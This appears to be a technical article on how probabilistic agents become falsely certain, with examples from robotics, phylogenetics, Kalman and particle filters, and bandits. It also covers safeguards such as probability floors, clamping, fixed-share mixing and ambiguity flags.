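# Uncertainty floors and ambiguity flags: how agents can avoid false certainty and act cautiously when their models disagree

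## What a belief state is and when it is too sure

Uncertainty floors and ambiguity flags are safeguards for agents that act on probabilities. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a program that runs a factory, or a person. It rarely knows the state of the world for certain, so it works from a set of probabilities and revises them as observations come in. If the revisions push nearly all the probability onto something false, the agent has no reason to check and acts as boldly as if it were right. An uncertainty floor is a lower limit on how much doubt the agent's probabilities must retain, whatever the evidence. An ambiguity flag is a signal that removes risky actions from the agent's options when its rival explanations of the world conflict or when none of them fits. These names are descriptive, not standard terms, and statisticians,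 roboticists and economists have their own words for the same devices.

### Belief states

Someone switches on a robot in either a kitchen or a workshop without telling it which. The robot's belief state is a pair of numbers, 50% for each room. The term is standard in research on planning for agents that cannot observe their situation directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a belief state as a probability distribution over the states of the world, which means that each possible state has a number, none of the numbers is negative, and they add up to one.

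They considered having the agent remember only the most probable state, but found this insufficient. A lost agent needs to know that it is lost, since it may then do better to ask for directions or look for a landmark than to press on. In their example, a robot in an office building is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. Remembering only the most probable location would discard this uncertainty. A properly computed belief state, however, is all the memory the agent needs, because the rest of its history of actions and observations would add no information about where it is now.

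Kaelbling and colleagues also work through an example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third square from the west is the goal. The robot can tell only whether it has reached the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, but it stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. At the start, it considers itself equally likely to be on any of the other three squares. After one move east without reaching the goal, its belief is 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After a second such move, the figures are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. None of the three drops to zero, because the robot's calculation allows for moves in the wrong direction. Without that allowance, the same two moves would leave the robot 100% certain that it was on the fourth square, although the true chance that it was somewhere else would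 still be 26.4%.

The assumed slip rate is part of the robot's model, which is a hypothesis about how the world produces observations. An agent usually weighs several models at once, and its belief state can assign probabilities to models as well as rooms.

### Bayes' rule as addition

Suppose the robot has a camera that reports "window" on 80% of looks in the kitchen and on 20% of looks in the workshop. Bayes' rule tells the robot how to revise its belief after a report x. In odds form it reads:

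P(kitchen | x) / P(workshop | x) = [P(x | kitchen) / P(x | workshop)] × [P(kitchen) / P(workshop)]

The last factor is the prior odds, here 1:1. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report was in each room. For a "window" report the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4:1 and the probability of the kitchen rises to 80%. A second "window" report multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, which raises the probability to 94.1%.

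Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds form, which *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) sets out for two competing hypotheses, is:

posterior log-odds = weight of evidence + prior log-odds

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. Each "window" report therefore adds 2 bits in favour of the kitchen, and each "no window" report subtracts 2. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of someone wondering whether a friend is coming to collect them. Starting from even odds, evidence of −1, +2 and +1 bits adds up to +2 bits, or a probability of 80%. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the statistician I. J. Good showed that no other measure of evidence both adds up across independent observations and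 respects the likelihood principle. Under that principle, data bear on hypotheses only through the probability each hypothesis gave the data.

| Log-odds (bits) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4:1 | 80% |
| 4 | 16:1 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | about a million to one | 99.9999% |

Ten more "window" reports than "no window" reports are enough to reach the bottom row. The table has no rows for probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 because they lie at minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale, as *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) states. No finite amount of evidence can move an agent to either probability. An agent that starts at one of them can never leave, since adding or subtracting a finite number does not change an infinite one. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the advice to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic.

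Adding the bits is valid only when each observation provides new information. If the robot stands still and photographs the same misleading reflection ten times, it will still add up 20 bits of evidence, when the correct total is closer to 2.

### Measuring a belief

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a belief state is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

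The two-room robot starts with an entropy of 1 bit. Its entropy falls to 0.72 bits when it is 80% sure of one room, 0.32 bits at 94.1%, and zero at certainty. With eight equally likely rooms, the entropy would be 3 bits. Entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, not whether it is correct, so a robot that is certain of the wrong room also has zero entropy.

To find out whether confidence is justified, someone has to compare it with outcomes. An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the claims it holds at 90% turn out true nine times in ten. Suppose the robot names its room on 400 occasions and a person checks each claim:

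| Stated probability | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| 99% | 100 | 88 | 88% |

This invented robot is well calibrated when it is unsure but overconfident when it is sure. In the bottom row, it is wrong twelve times as often as its stated confidence implies. Calibration alone is not enough, though, because a robot that spends half its time in each room and always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about where it is.

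The logarithmic score rewards both calibration and information. If an agent gives an event probability p and the event happens, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 3.3 bits for 10%, 6.6 bits for 1% and about 20 bits for one in a million. Every halving of p adds another bit, so the loss has no upper limit. At p = 0 it is infinite, and no number of earlier successes can offset it. The Brier score, another common measure, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the loss on a yes-or-no question is at most 1, and forecasts of 99.9% and 100% receive almost the same loss when the claim is false.

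An agent minimizes its average logarithmic loss by stating the true probabilities. In the bottom row of the table, the robot's overconfidence gives it an average loss of 0.81 bits per claim, compared with 0.53 if it had said 88%. If its 99% claims had been true 99% of the time, its average loss would have been only 0.08 bits, which is the entropy of a 99–1 belief. An agent is too sure when its average loss is well above the entropy of its own forecasts.

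*Bayes, E-values and Testing* defines the weight of evidence for one hypothesis against another as the difference between their logarithmic losses on the data. Bayes' rule therefore shifts probability towards the model with the lower loss, even when both models have predicted the data badly.

### Confidence that the evidence has earned

High confidence is often justified. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has only one action left, opening a door beats listening only when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Over a long run, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on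 one side than on the other. Each report carries 2.5 bits of evidence, so the agent opens a door at 5 bits, or 97% confidence.

Lowering the reliability of listening to 65% changed the best policy, so the agent had to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door. Each report is then worth only 0.9 bits, and a lead of five brings the agent to about 96% confidence. This is nearly the same final confidence as before, but the agent needs more reports to reach it.

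If the two versions are combined, the true reliability is 65% but the agent's model puts it at 85%. The agent stops after a lead of two reports, 97% sure, but picks the right door only 77.5% of the time. It calculates that opening the door will gain 6.7 points on average, when doing so actually loses 14.7. Inspecting the belief state would not reveal the error, because 97% looks the same whether or not the evidence justifies it. The error is a mismatch between the model and the world, and the planning method assumes that the two match. It starts from what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics".

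### Risk and ambiguity

The agent in front of the doors assigned a probability to where the tiger was, but it should also have been unsure about the 85%. Economists use "risk" for uncertainty where the probabilities are known, as with dice, and "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, and the standard illustrations are two thought experiments with urns by Daniel Ellsberg.

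The first experiment uses two urns of 100 balls each. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if the player draws the colour they bet on. Whether the bet is on red or on black, most people would rather draw from the known urn. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50%, and the second implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

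The second experiment uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Within each pair, yellow pays the same whichever bet is chosen, so it should not affect the choice under the axioms of the statistician L. J. Savage, then the leading account of rational choice. Anyone who prefers red in the first pair should therefore prefer "red or yellow" in the second. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not follow the axioms in such cases and do not wish to, yet still behave in a deliberate and orderly way. A minority chose the ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

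A defender of the axioms can answer that an agent should adopt some probability for the unknown mix. With no reason to favour either colour, that gives 50% red for both urns, but the two probabilities respond differently to evidence. Suppose the agent treats every mix from 0 to 100 red balls as equally likely, draws one red ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball is red rises to 67% for the unknown urn and stays at 50% for the known one. The belief state therefore does contain the difference between the urns, but an agent that values a single bet by its average payoff doesn't use it.

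*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to artificial agents. It calls an agent that maximises its average payoff under its beliefs "ambiguity-neutral", because the agent acts in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The paper notes that ambiguity has no widely accepted formal definition, and represents it by giving the agent several rival prior beliefs instead of one. Ambiguity is low when these priors predict much the same future and high when they predict different ones. The agent may then assume the worst of the candidate priors, or switch to a default policy such as stopping.

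On this account, learning turns ambiguity into risk because the rival beliefs converge on the best model in the agent's collection as data accumulate. That is reassuring only if that model is a good one. Misspecification means that none of the agent's models is true. It can lead to collapse, where nearly all probability concentrates on one model or state even though the evidence does not justify it.

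### Where the safeguards act

A minimal example of misspecification is an agent that watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but has only two models, "heads 40%" and "heads 60%". The models are equally wrong, yet over a long run of tosses the agent will spend most of its time nearly certain of one or the other.

Safeguards can apply at several points between an observation and the harm a false belief might cause. Floors and tempering change the belief. A floor stops a probability, a variance or the entropy from falling below a set limit, and tempering raises the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation moves the log-odds by only a fraction of its full weight. A flag limits which actions the agent may take. When the models' predictions are too far apart, or the observations are too far from all of them, the flag restricts the agent to a fallback action: stop, ask, gather information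 or follow a policy known to be safe. Decision rules determine how the agent chooses among the remaining options, given the set of models it still considers plausible. A risk budget caps the whole plan's total probability of failure or its expected loss in the worst cases.

These devices catch different errors. A floor of 1% under each door would not have helped the agent with the overrated hearing, because its 97% belief still left 3% on the other door. Tempering with a power of about 0.36 would have fully corrected the error by shrinking each report from 2.5 bits to the correct 0.9 bits, but whoever chose that power would have needed to know the true reliability. A flag could have worked without that knowledge. Two successive reports should agree about 75% of the time with 85% hearing but only about 55% of the time with 65% hearing, and the agent could detect that difference by listening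 enough times before opening a door. A risk budget that allowed a 5% chance of meeting the tiger would have let the agent go ahead, because the agent would have calculated its 3% risk from the same mistaken belief.

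## How a belief becomes falsely certain

An agent can become falsely certain even when its observations are accurate and its arithmetic is correct. This happens when it judges a fair coin using only the models "heads 40%" and "heads 60%", because neither model is true. An agent can also become falsely certain by counting the same evidence several times, by tracking its belief state with an approximation that loses part of it, or by choosing to stop testing an option that once looked bad.

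### The fair-coin paradox

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call the coin example the fair-coin paradox. Suppose the agent starts with 50% on each model and then sees x heads in n tosses. Every head multiplies the odds of "40%" against "60%" by 0.4/0.6, and every tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.4. A head and a tail cancel out, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. That surplus is x − (n − x), or 2x − n, which gives

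P(40% | data) / P(60% | data) = (0.4/0.6)^(2x − n)

Both models stay between 1% and 99% only if the surplus is smaller than log 99 / log 1.5, or 11.33, in either direction. After an even number of tosses, the surplus is also even, so only the 11 even values from −10 to 10 qualify. There are still only 11 after a million tosses, while the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

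| Tosses | Typical surplus | Chance that the posterior is between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A surplus of 32 already produces odds of more than 400,000 to 1.

Before the first toss, the agent puts half its probability on 40% and half on 60%, so it gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, which is exactly right. After 1,000 tosses its forecast is usually very close to 40% or 60%, so the data have made it worse. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports a similar decline for a fair coin when the two models are 30% and 60%. The average forecast was close to 50% after a few tosses and then moved towards 60%, the model closer to the truth.

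The tosses contain evidence against both models. Each has an average logarithmic loss of 1.029 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the true model, "heads 50%". After 1,000 tosses, the difference averages about 29 bits, which is odds of several hundred million to one in favor of the true model. But Bayes' rule compares only the models that the agent has, and the loss they share cancels out of the odds between them.

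Improving one of the models reduces false certainty only slowly as data accumulate. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% one, which is closer to the true 50% than the 60% model is. Over 1,000 tosses, the evidence favors the 42% model by about 11 bits on average, but chance typically shifts the total by 17 bits in either direction. In 14.8% of datasets of that size, the agent sees at least 517 heads and gives the worse model more than 99%. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the effect of chance only with its square root, so the agent must eventually favor the better model. Until about 11,600 tosses, however, it still gives the worse one over 99% in more than 1% of datasets. Yang and Zhu describe the method as liable to "become overconfident before it becomes reliable". They did not find this problem when both models err in the same direction, as with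 40% and 42%.

### Good, bad and ugly behaviour

Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally good models by what happens to the posterior as the dataset grows.

| Behaviour | Models compared | Posterior in large datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Identical, or overlapping where they fit best | The same moderate value nearly every time | Fair coin: "between 40% and 60%" against "anything from 0% to 100%" gives the narrower model 5/6 |
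| Bad | Different, but with the same predictions once fitted | Varies between datasets like a random number | Unbiased balance: "reads too low" against "reads too high" |
| Ugly | Equally wrong, with different predictions even once fitted | Close to 0 or close to 1 | Fair coin: 40% against 60% |

In the balance example, if the agent knows how noisy the balance is, its posterior for "reads too low" is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If it overestimates the balance's precision, the posterior tends to land near 0 or 1. Yang and Zhu consider this case less serious than the coin example because an agent that also checked its estimate of the bias would find it close to zero under both models and see that the models hardly differ.

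Biologists encountered this problem when they began using DNA to infer the family trees of species. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave its tree a probability of 99.99%. The tree was biologically reasonable, but Yang and Zhu call the probability uncomfortably high. Later analyses have returned 100% so often that biologists commonly report only the probabilities below 100%.

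The star-tree paradox shows false certainty in a controlled setting. Researchers simulate DNA for three species that split from their common ancestor at the same moment, so the true tree is a star. They then use a program to divide probability among three other trees, each of which makes a different pair of species the closest relatives. The data favour none of these trees, so most biologists would want each to get a probability of one third, but the program sometimes assigns nearly all the probability to one.

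Longer sequences do not fix this. Steel and Matsen proved in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences* that, for a broad class of priors, the chance that a given tree gets more than, say, 99% of the posterior probability does not fall to zero as the sequences lengthen. Kolaczkowski and Thornton's 2006 simulations had suggested otherwise, but they used data in which every pattern occurred at exactly its expected frequency. Real sequences always deviate somewhat from their expected frequencies, and those deviations are enough to make one tree look nearly certain.

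In that version each candidate tree can match the star by shrinking a branch to nothing, so the behaviour is only "bad". Real analyses also get the process of evolution wrong. Yang and Zhu simulated four species whose DNA changed at different rates at different sites, then analysed the data as if the rates were equal. The share of datasets in which one tree got a probability above 99% rose from 8% for the shortest sequences to 97% for the longest. When the true tree differed slightly from a star, a wrong tree got a probability above 99% in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000 sites.

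A defender of Bayes' rule can blame the user for leaving out the true model. For the coin, adding "heads 50%" would solve the problem. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this position, but reply that three decades of work have already produced elaborate models of evolution, and that nobody wants an inference method to be this sensitive to the model. Adding the star tree is also questionable, because the simultaneous split it assumes may not be biologically plausible.

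### Overconfidence in published comparisons

Oelrich and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, documented the same pattern of overconfidence in one prominent application from economics and one from neuroscience. They observe that the posterior often concentrates on a single model even when other measures of fit or forecasting ability don't strongly favor any model, and that a moderate change in the data can easily shift it to another. A researcher with only the original data would see one confident answer and no sign that a moderately different sample could have produced a different one.

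To find the cause, they derived how much the Bayes factor varies from sample to sample in linear regression. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio between two whole models, each averaged over its own unknown parameters. They concluded that overconfidence is likely under three conditions:

- The models approximate the true process in very different ways.
- The models are very flexible and have many free parameters that they do not share.
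- The models underestimate how variable the data are.

The coin agent meets the first condition because its two models err in opposite directions. An agent that overrates the precision of its balance meets the last. The middle condition matters because each model can fit different chance patterns in the data. As a remedy, *Reproducible Model Selection* (2020) proposes averaging the posteriors from many bootstrapped datasets, each drawn at random from the original.

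### Where a misspecified posterior settles

Statisticians often distrust posterior probabilities for a short list of models but accept them for a continuous quantity, such as a coin's chance of heads. A 2024 blog post on Oelrich and colleagues' paper points out that this distinction is hard to justify, because a list of models can be embedded in a continuous range and a continuous range can be divided into a list.

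When an agent considers a continuous range of models, its posterior usually settles on the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. That divergence is the average extra logarithmic loss from forecasting with the model instead of the true probabilities. If a coin is fair, an agent that allows any chance of heads from 55% to 70% will therefore settle on 55%. As before, the extra loss adds up over tosses, so a model that loses an extra 0.01 bits per toss falls 10 bits behind over 1,000 tosses and 100 bits behind over 10,000.

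The posterior also narrows at a rate that depends on the model's assumptions, even if they are wrong. For example, an agent estimating an average might assume that its measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the real figure is 3. After 100 measurements, its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across datasets is 0.3. Its 95% interval therefore contains the true average only 49% of the time. Another 10,000 measurements would not raise that percentage, because the interval and the estimate's actual error shrink at the same rate. If the real standard deviation were a third of the assumed one, the interval would be three times too wide.

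Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the general result. For a single parameter and n independent observations, the two variances are:

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nD)

actual variance of the estimate ≈ V / (nD²)

D measures how sharply the model's log-likelihood curves at its peak, and V measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood actually varies between observations. If the model is true, V equals D and the formulas agree. In the example, D is 1 and V is 9. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich variance because, with several parameters, V becomes a matrix between two copies of the inverse of D. Jewson (2026) concludes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data generally does not repair a misspecified model, although it reduces the influence of a bad prior. Franssen (2025) notes in a comment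 on *Model uncertainty and missing data* that the error can lead to too much confidence or too little.

Convergence on the closest model isn't guaranteed either. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted ordinary linear regressions that assumed constant noise to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly poor models with more and more terms. Convergence can depend on whether the model set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted mixture of its members. Bochkina describes simulations with a non-convex set in which the posterior approached the best mixture rather than the best single model. The coin agent's set isn't convex because it excludes the equal mixture of 40% and 60%, even though that mixture gives the correct probability for the next toss.

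### Counting one report many times

An agent can have the true hypothesis in its set and still become falsely certain if it treats copies of one report as independent. Suppose a sensor is right 75% of the time, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten independent reports in the same direction would move even odds to 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. If the ten are copies of one reading, the correct odds are still 3 to 1. An agent that counts them as independent will be 99.998% confident but right only 75% of the time. Its average log loss will be about 4 bits per claim, compared with 0.8 if it had said 75%.

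An agent also becomes too certain when it treats partly dependent measurements as independent. If each pair of errors among n measurements has correlation r, the average of those measurements is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand measurements are worth about ten independent ones.

Groups of sensors or robots can become falsely certain when they share conclusions. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes "double counting" or "rumor propagation", in which data that an agent sent out come back to it. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the case of two agents that keep combining the same estimate until both put its error at zero. If each exchange doubles the assumed amount of information, ten exchanges cut the stated variance to about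 a thousandth of its starting value, although neither agent has made a new observation. A language-model agent can make the same mistake if it treats its own earlier notes as new evidence.

The tempting formula is to multiply the two agents' beliefs together. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) prints it with the label "WRONG!" beside it. The correct rule also divides by whatever the agents already had in common:

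combined belief ∝ (belief of A × belief of B) / shared belief

If both agents hold odds of 3 to 1 because of the same report, multiplying their odds gives 9 to 1, and dividing by the shared 3 to 1 restores the correct odds of 3 to 1. But the agents need to know what information they share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that they must track where every piece of information came from, which becomes difficult once messages can travel by several routes. Loops also cause overcounting inside a single program. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) compares the effect among agents to belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages between the variables of a model and overcounts them when the links form a loop.

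Dependence between data points is an obvious possible explanation when confidence looks too high, but it isn't always the right one. Some biologists attributed the extreme probabilities of evolutionary trees to dependence, since neighbouring sites in a gene may change together. Yang and Zhu tested this explanation against biologists' observations. It predicts worse overconfidence in DNA that codes for proteins, where sites depend on one another more, but the extreme probabilities are more common in non-coding DNA.

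### Filters that stop listening

A filter is a program that keeps a running estimate of something that changes, such as a robot's position. The Kalman filter represents its belief by a mean and a variance P. When an observation with error variance R arrives, the filter computes

K = P / (P + R)

new mean = old mean + K × (observation − old mean)

new P = (1 − K) × P

The gain K sets how far each observation moves the estimate. Between observations, the filter increases the estimate's variance, P, to account for movement it cannot predict. If the designer sets that increase to zero, P can only shrink, and K is about 1/n after n observations.

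Suppose the designer assumes that a robot is standing still when it moves forward 1 centimetre per step, and that each position reading has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. After 1,000 steps, the filter's estimate is the average of all the readings, which is about 5 metres behind the robot, but its stated standard deviation is only 3 millimetres. The next reading will be about 5 metres from the estimate and will move it by only 5 millimetres. The formula for the variance P doesn't use the observed values, so P keeps shrinking however badly the predictions fail. Engineers call this divergence. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes it as estimation error that does not decrease, and links it to filters that underestimate their own errors.

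Computing limits can also make weather forecasts falsely certain. The atmosphere has too many variables for a full table of variances and correlations, so an ensemble Kalman filter estimates them from a small set of simulated states. Chance then produces correlations between unrelated places. The error formula in *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) implies that, with 20 simulated states, two unrelated places will typically show a correlation of about 0.23, however far apart they are. An observation in one place then lowers the stated uncertainty about the other, even though it carries no information about that place. According to the same review, divergence in large geophysical systems is "almost systematic" without countermeasures. The usual fixes suppress long-distance correlations and inflate the variance.

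Particle filters fail in a different way. They represent a belief by a set of guesses, called particles, each of which stands for one possible state. After an observation, the filter weights each particle by how well it predicted that observation, then draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate good guesses and drop poor ones. With 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 1% has about ten. Suppose these ten are near the truth and a misleading report counts 20 to 1 against them. Exact Bayesian calculation would lower their probability to 0.05%, and three equally strong reports in their favor would later raise it to 80%. But the filter has a 60% chance of drawing none of the ten, which would reduce the true state's probability to exactly zero. If the state doesn't change and the filter adds no random movement, later reports cannot bring it back. Practitioners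 call this particle depletion.

Depletion can occur without any misleading evidence. Suppose 500 particles represent the kitchen and 500 the workshop, and a broken camera reports nothing useful. Each redraw still changes the split slightly by chance. If the filter redraws after every report, it will lose all the particles for one room after about 1,400 rounds on average. It will then assign the other room a probability of 100%, even though it has received no evidence about the location.

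### Giving up on the alternatives

The agents discussed so far had no control over what they observed. When an agent's actions affect what it observes, a wrong belief can lead it to avoid the actions that would reveal the error. The standard setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked.

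A greedy agent always takes the arm with the best average so far. Suppose arm A pays 1 point 80% of the time, arm B pays 1 point 50% of the time, and the agent tries each once. There is a 10% chance that A pays nothing and B pays a point. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so the agent plays B forever. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that with payoffs of 0 or 1, a greedy agent permanently discards the arms that pay nothing at first. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), this failure remains substantially likely even when the agent starts with many samples of each arm, and some chance of failure is typical for bandits with separate arms.

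Correct Bayesian updating does not prevent this either. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that an agent that updates correctly but always takes the arm that currently looks best may never try the other one. With two arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent never tries the second arm is at least the difference between the two expected payoffs at the start. If those are 0.6 and 0.5, the chance is at least 10%. This is because, when the agent first switches to the second arm, it no longer expects any advantage from the first. The initial advantage of 0.1 must therefore come entirely from the cases in which the agent never switches, and in those the advantage can be at most 1.

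Stopping early can even be the best policy. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a 2019 survey, cites a result dating back to Rothschild in 1974 that an agent playing optimally but valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones has a positive chance of settling on the wrong arm for good. The survey adds that the result depends on this discounting, and that the corresponding rule for undiscounted payoffs does learn which arm is best.

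For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One always yields half a point. The other yields either a full point every time or nothing every time, so a single try would show which. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, trying the second arm is worthwhile only when the agent gives at least a 9% chance to its yielding a full point. If each reward counts for 1% less, the threshold falls to about 1%, and with no discounting, any chance above zero is enough.

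An agent whose belief is below the threshold has no reason to experiment, so it will get no observation that could change that belief, which makes the earlier errors harder to undo. For example, an agent that starts from even odds and hears one 3-to-1 report against the untried arm should still give the arm a 25% chance and test it. If it counts that report ten times, it gives the arm a chance of 1 in 59,050 and never tries it.

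## Floors that keep probabilities and variances above zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named Cromwell's rule, illustrated it by saying that an agent should leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, even if only one in a million. Otherwise, the agent would be unmoved by an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

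The rule limits an agent's starting probabilities, but later evidence can still push them very close to 0 or 1. The agent that judges a fair coin with the models "heads 40%" and "heads 60%" obeys the rule, because it starts with 50% on each. If it then sees 60 more heads than tails, a typical surplus for 3,600 tosses, the odds in favour of "60%" become 1.5^60, or about 37 billion to 1. The other model's probability is still above zero, but the agent would then have to see 60 more tails than heads to return to even odds. Rounding can even raise the leading model's probability to exactly 1, which the rule forbids. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that stores plain probabilities will do this once the surplus is a little over 90.

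A floor applies the spirit of Cromwell's rule after every observation instead of only before the first.

### Mixing and clamping

The simplest floor mixes the posterior with a small uniform share. For N models and a share α, the formula is

floored probability = (1 − α) × posterior + α/N

In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) describe a two-step update that the agent repeats after each observation. The agent first reduces each model's weight according to how badly it predicted, which under logarithmic loss is Bayes' rule. It then takes a fraction α of every model's weight and divides the total equally among all the models. With two models and an α of 2%, neither model's weight can fall below 1% or rise above 99%.

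Clamping leaves moderate beliefs alone and cuts off extreme ones. It works on the log-odds:

new log-odds = max(min(old log-odds + evidence, upper limit), lower limit)

*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) applies this rule in an open-source program that builds three-dimensional maps for robots. The program divides space into small cubes and stores the log-odds, in natural logarithms, that each cube contains an obstacle. A laser beam that ends inside a cube adds 0.85 to this value, and a beam that passes through subtracts 0.4. The program keeps the value between −2 and 3.5, so the probability of an obstacle stays between 12% and 97%.

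Without limits on the log-odds, a map adapts slowly to change. If 100 beams have passed through an open doorway, the log-odds for a cube there are −40. When someone closes the door, it takes 48 hits to raise the estimated probability of an obstacle above 50%. With the limits, it takes three. If the door has been closed for a long time and then opens, nine passing beams bring the probability back below 50%. The limits also save memory, because neighbouring cubes that have reached the same limit hold identical values and the program can merge them. Hornung and colleagues found that clamping and merging together improved compression by up to 44%.

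The drawback is that the map cannot distinguish a cube crossed by five beams from one crossed by five thousand. When Hornung and colleagues narrowed the limits, the maps took up less memory but diverged further from the unclamped ones. If the limits are narrow enough, a single reading determines whether a cube is marked free or occupied, and the map can no longer filter out noise. The team chose its limits by experiment, for laser scans of mostly static surroundings where people occasionally walk past or doors close. The maps were still accurate with those limits, matching between 95.8% and 98.5% of the cells in held-out scans from three datasets.

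The table compares the two kinds of floor for the coin. It assumes 60 heads in a row, the simplest run with a surplus of 60.

| Floor | Probability of the 60% model | Forecast of heads | Tails in a row needed to reach or pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All but 1 in 37 billion | 60.0% | 60 |
| Clamp at 1% and 99% | 99% | 59.8% | 12 |
| Uniform share of 2% | 97.1% | 59.4% | 8 |

The clamped agent needs 12 tails because odds of 99 to 1 equal the evidence from 11.33 tosses. An agent that uses mixing needs fewer because mixing pulls its belief towards the middle after every toss, so it never quite reaches 99%. If the coin is then swapped for one that really lands heads 40% of the time, the unfloored agent will take 300 tosses on average to return to even odds, while the clamped agent will take about 50.

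The forecast column shows that a floor does little while the agent is at its most confident. If the coin is fair, a forecast of 60% has an excess loss of 0.029 bits per toss, and a forecast of 59.8% reduces that by only 4%. The floor helps more over a very long series of fair tosses, because the clamped agent's belief keeps drifting from one limit to the other and spends time in between. The clamped agent is more than 90% sure of one of the wrong models about half the time, while the unfloored agent is almost always that sure. As a result, the clamped agent's average excess loss is roughly 40% lower. But a floor only moves weight between the models the agent already has, so it cannot add the missing model, "heads 50%".

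### Fixed share and its guarantee

The theory of prediction with expert advice shows how much a floor can increase or reduce an agent's prediction loss, without assuming anything about how the data arise. An "expert" is any source of predictions, such as one of the agent's models. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) compared their algorithm with an ideal forecaster who knows in hindsight where to divide the data into segments and which expert was best in each. The algorithm's regret is its loss minus this forecaster's loss.

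Their fixed-share update, in the notation of Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, is

new weight = α/(N − 1) + (1 − Nα/(N − 1)) × posterior

Here α is a switching rate, the fraction of its weight that each expert gives up. The algorithm divides this weight equally among the other N − 1 experts, so the floor for every expert is α/(N − 1). With two experts, a switching rate of 1% is equivalent to a uniform share of 2%.

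For T observations and m segments, Herbster and Warmuth's bound in bits is

regret ≤ log₂ N + (m − 1) log₂((N − 1)/α) − (T − m) log₂(1 − α)

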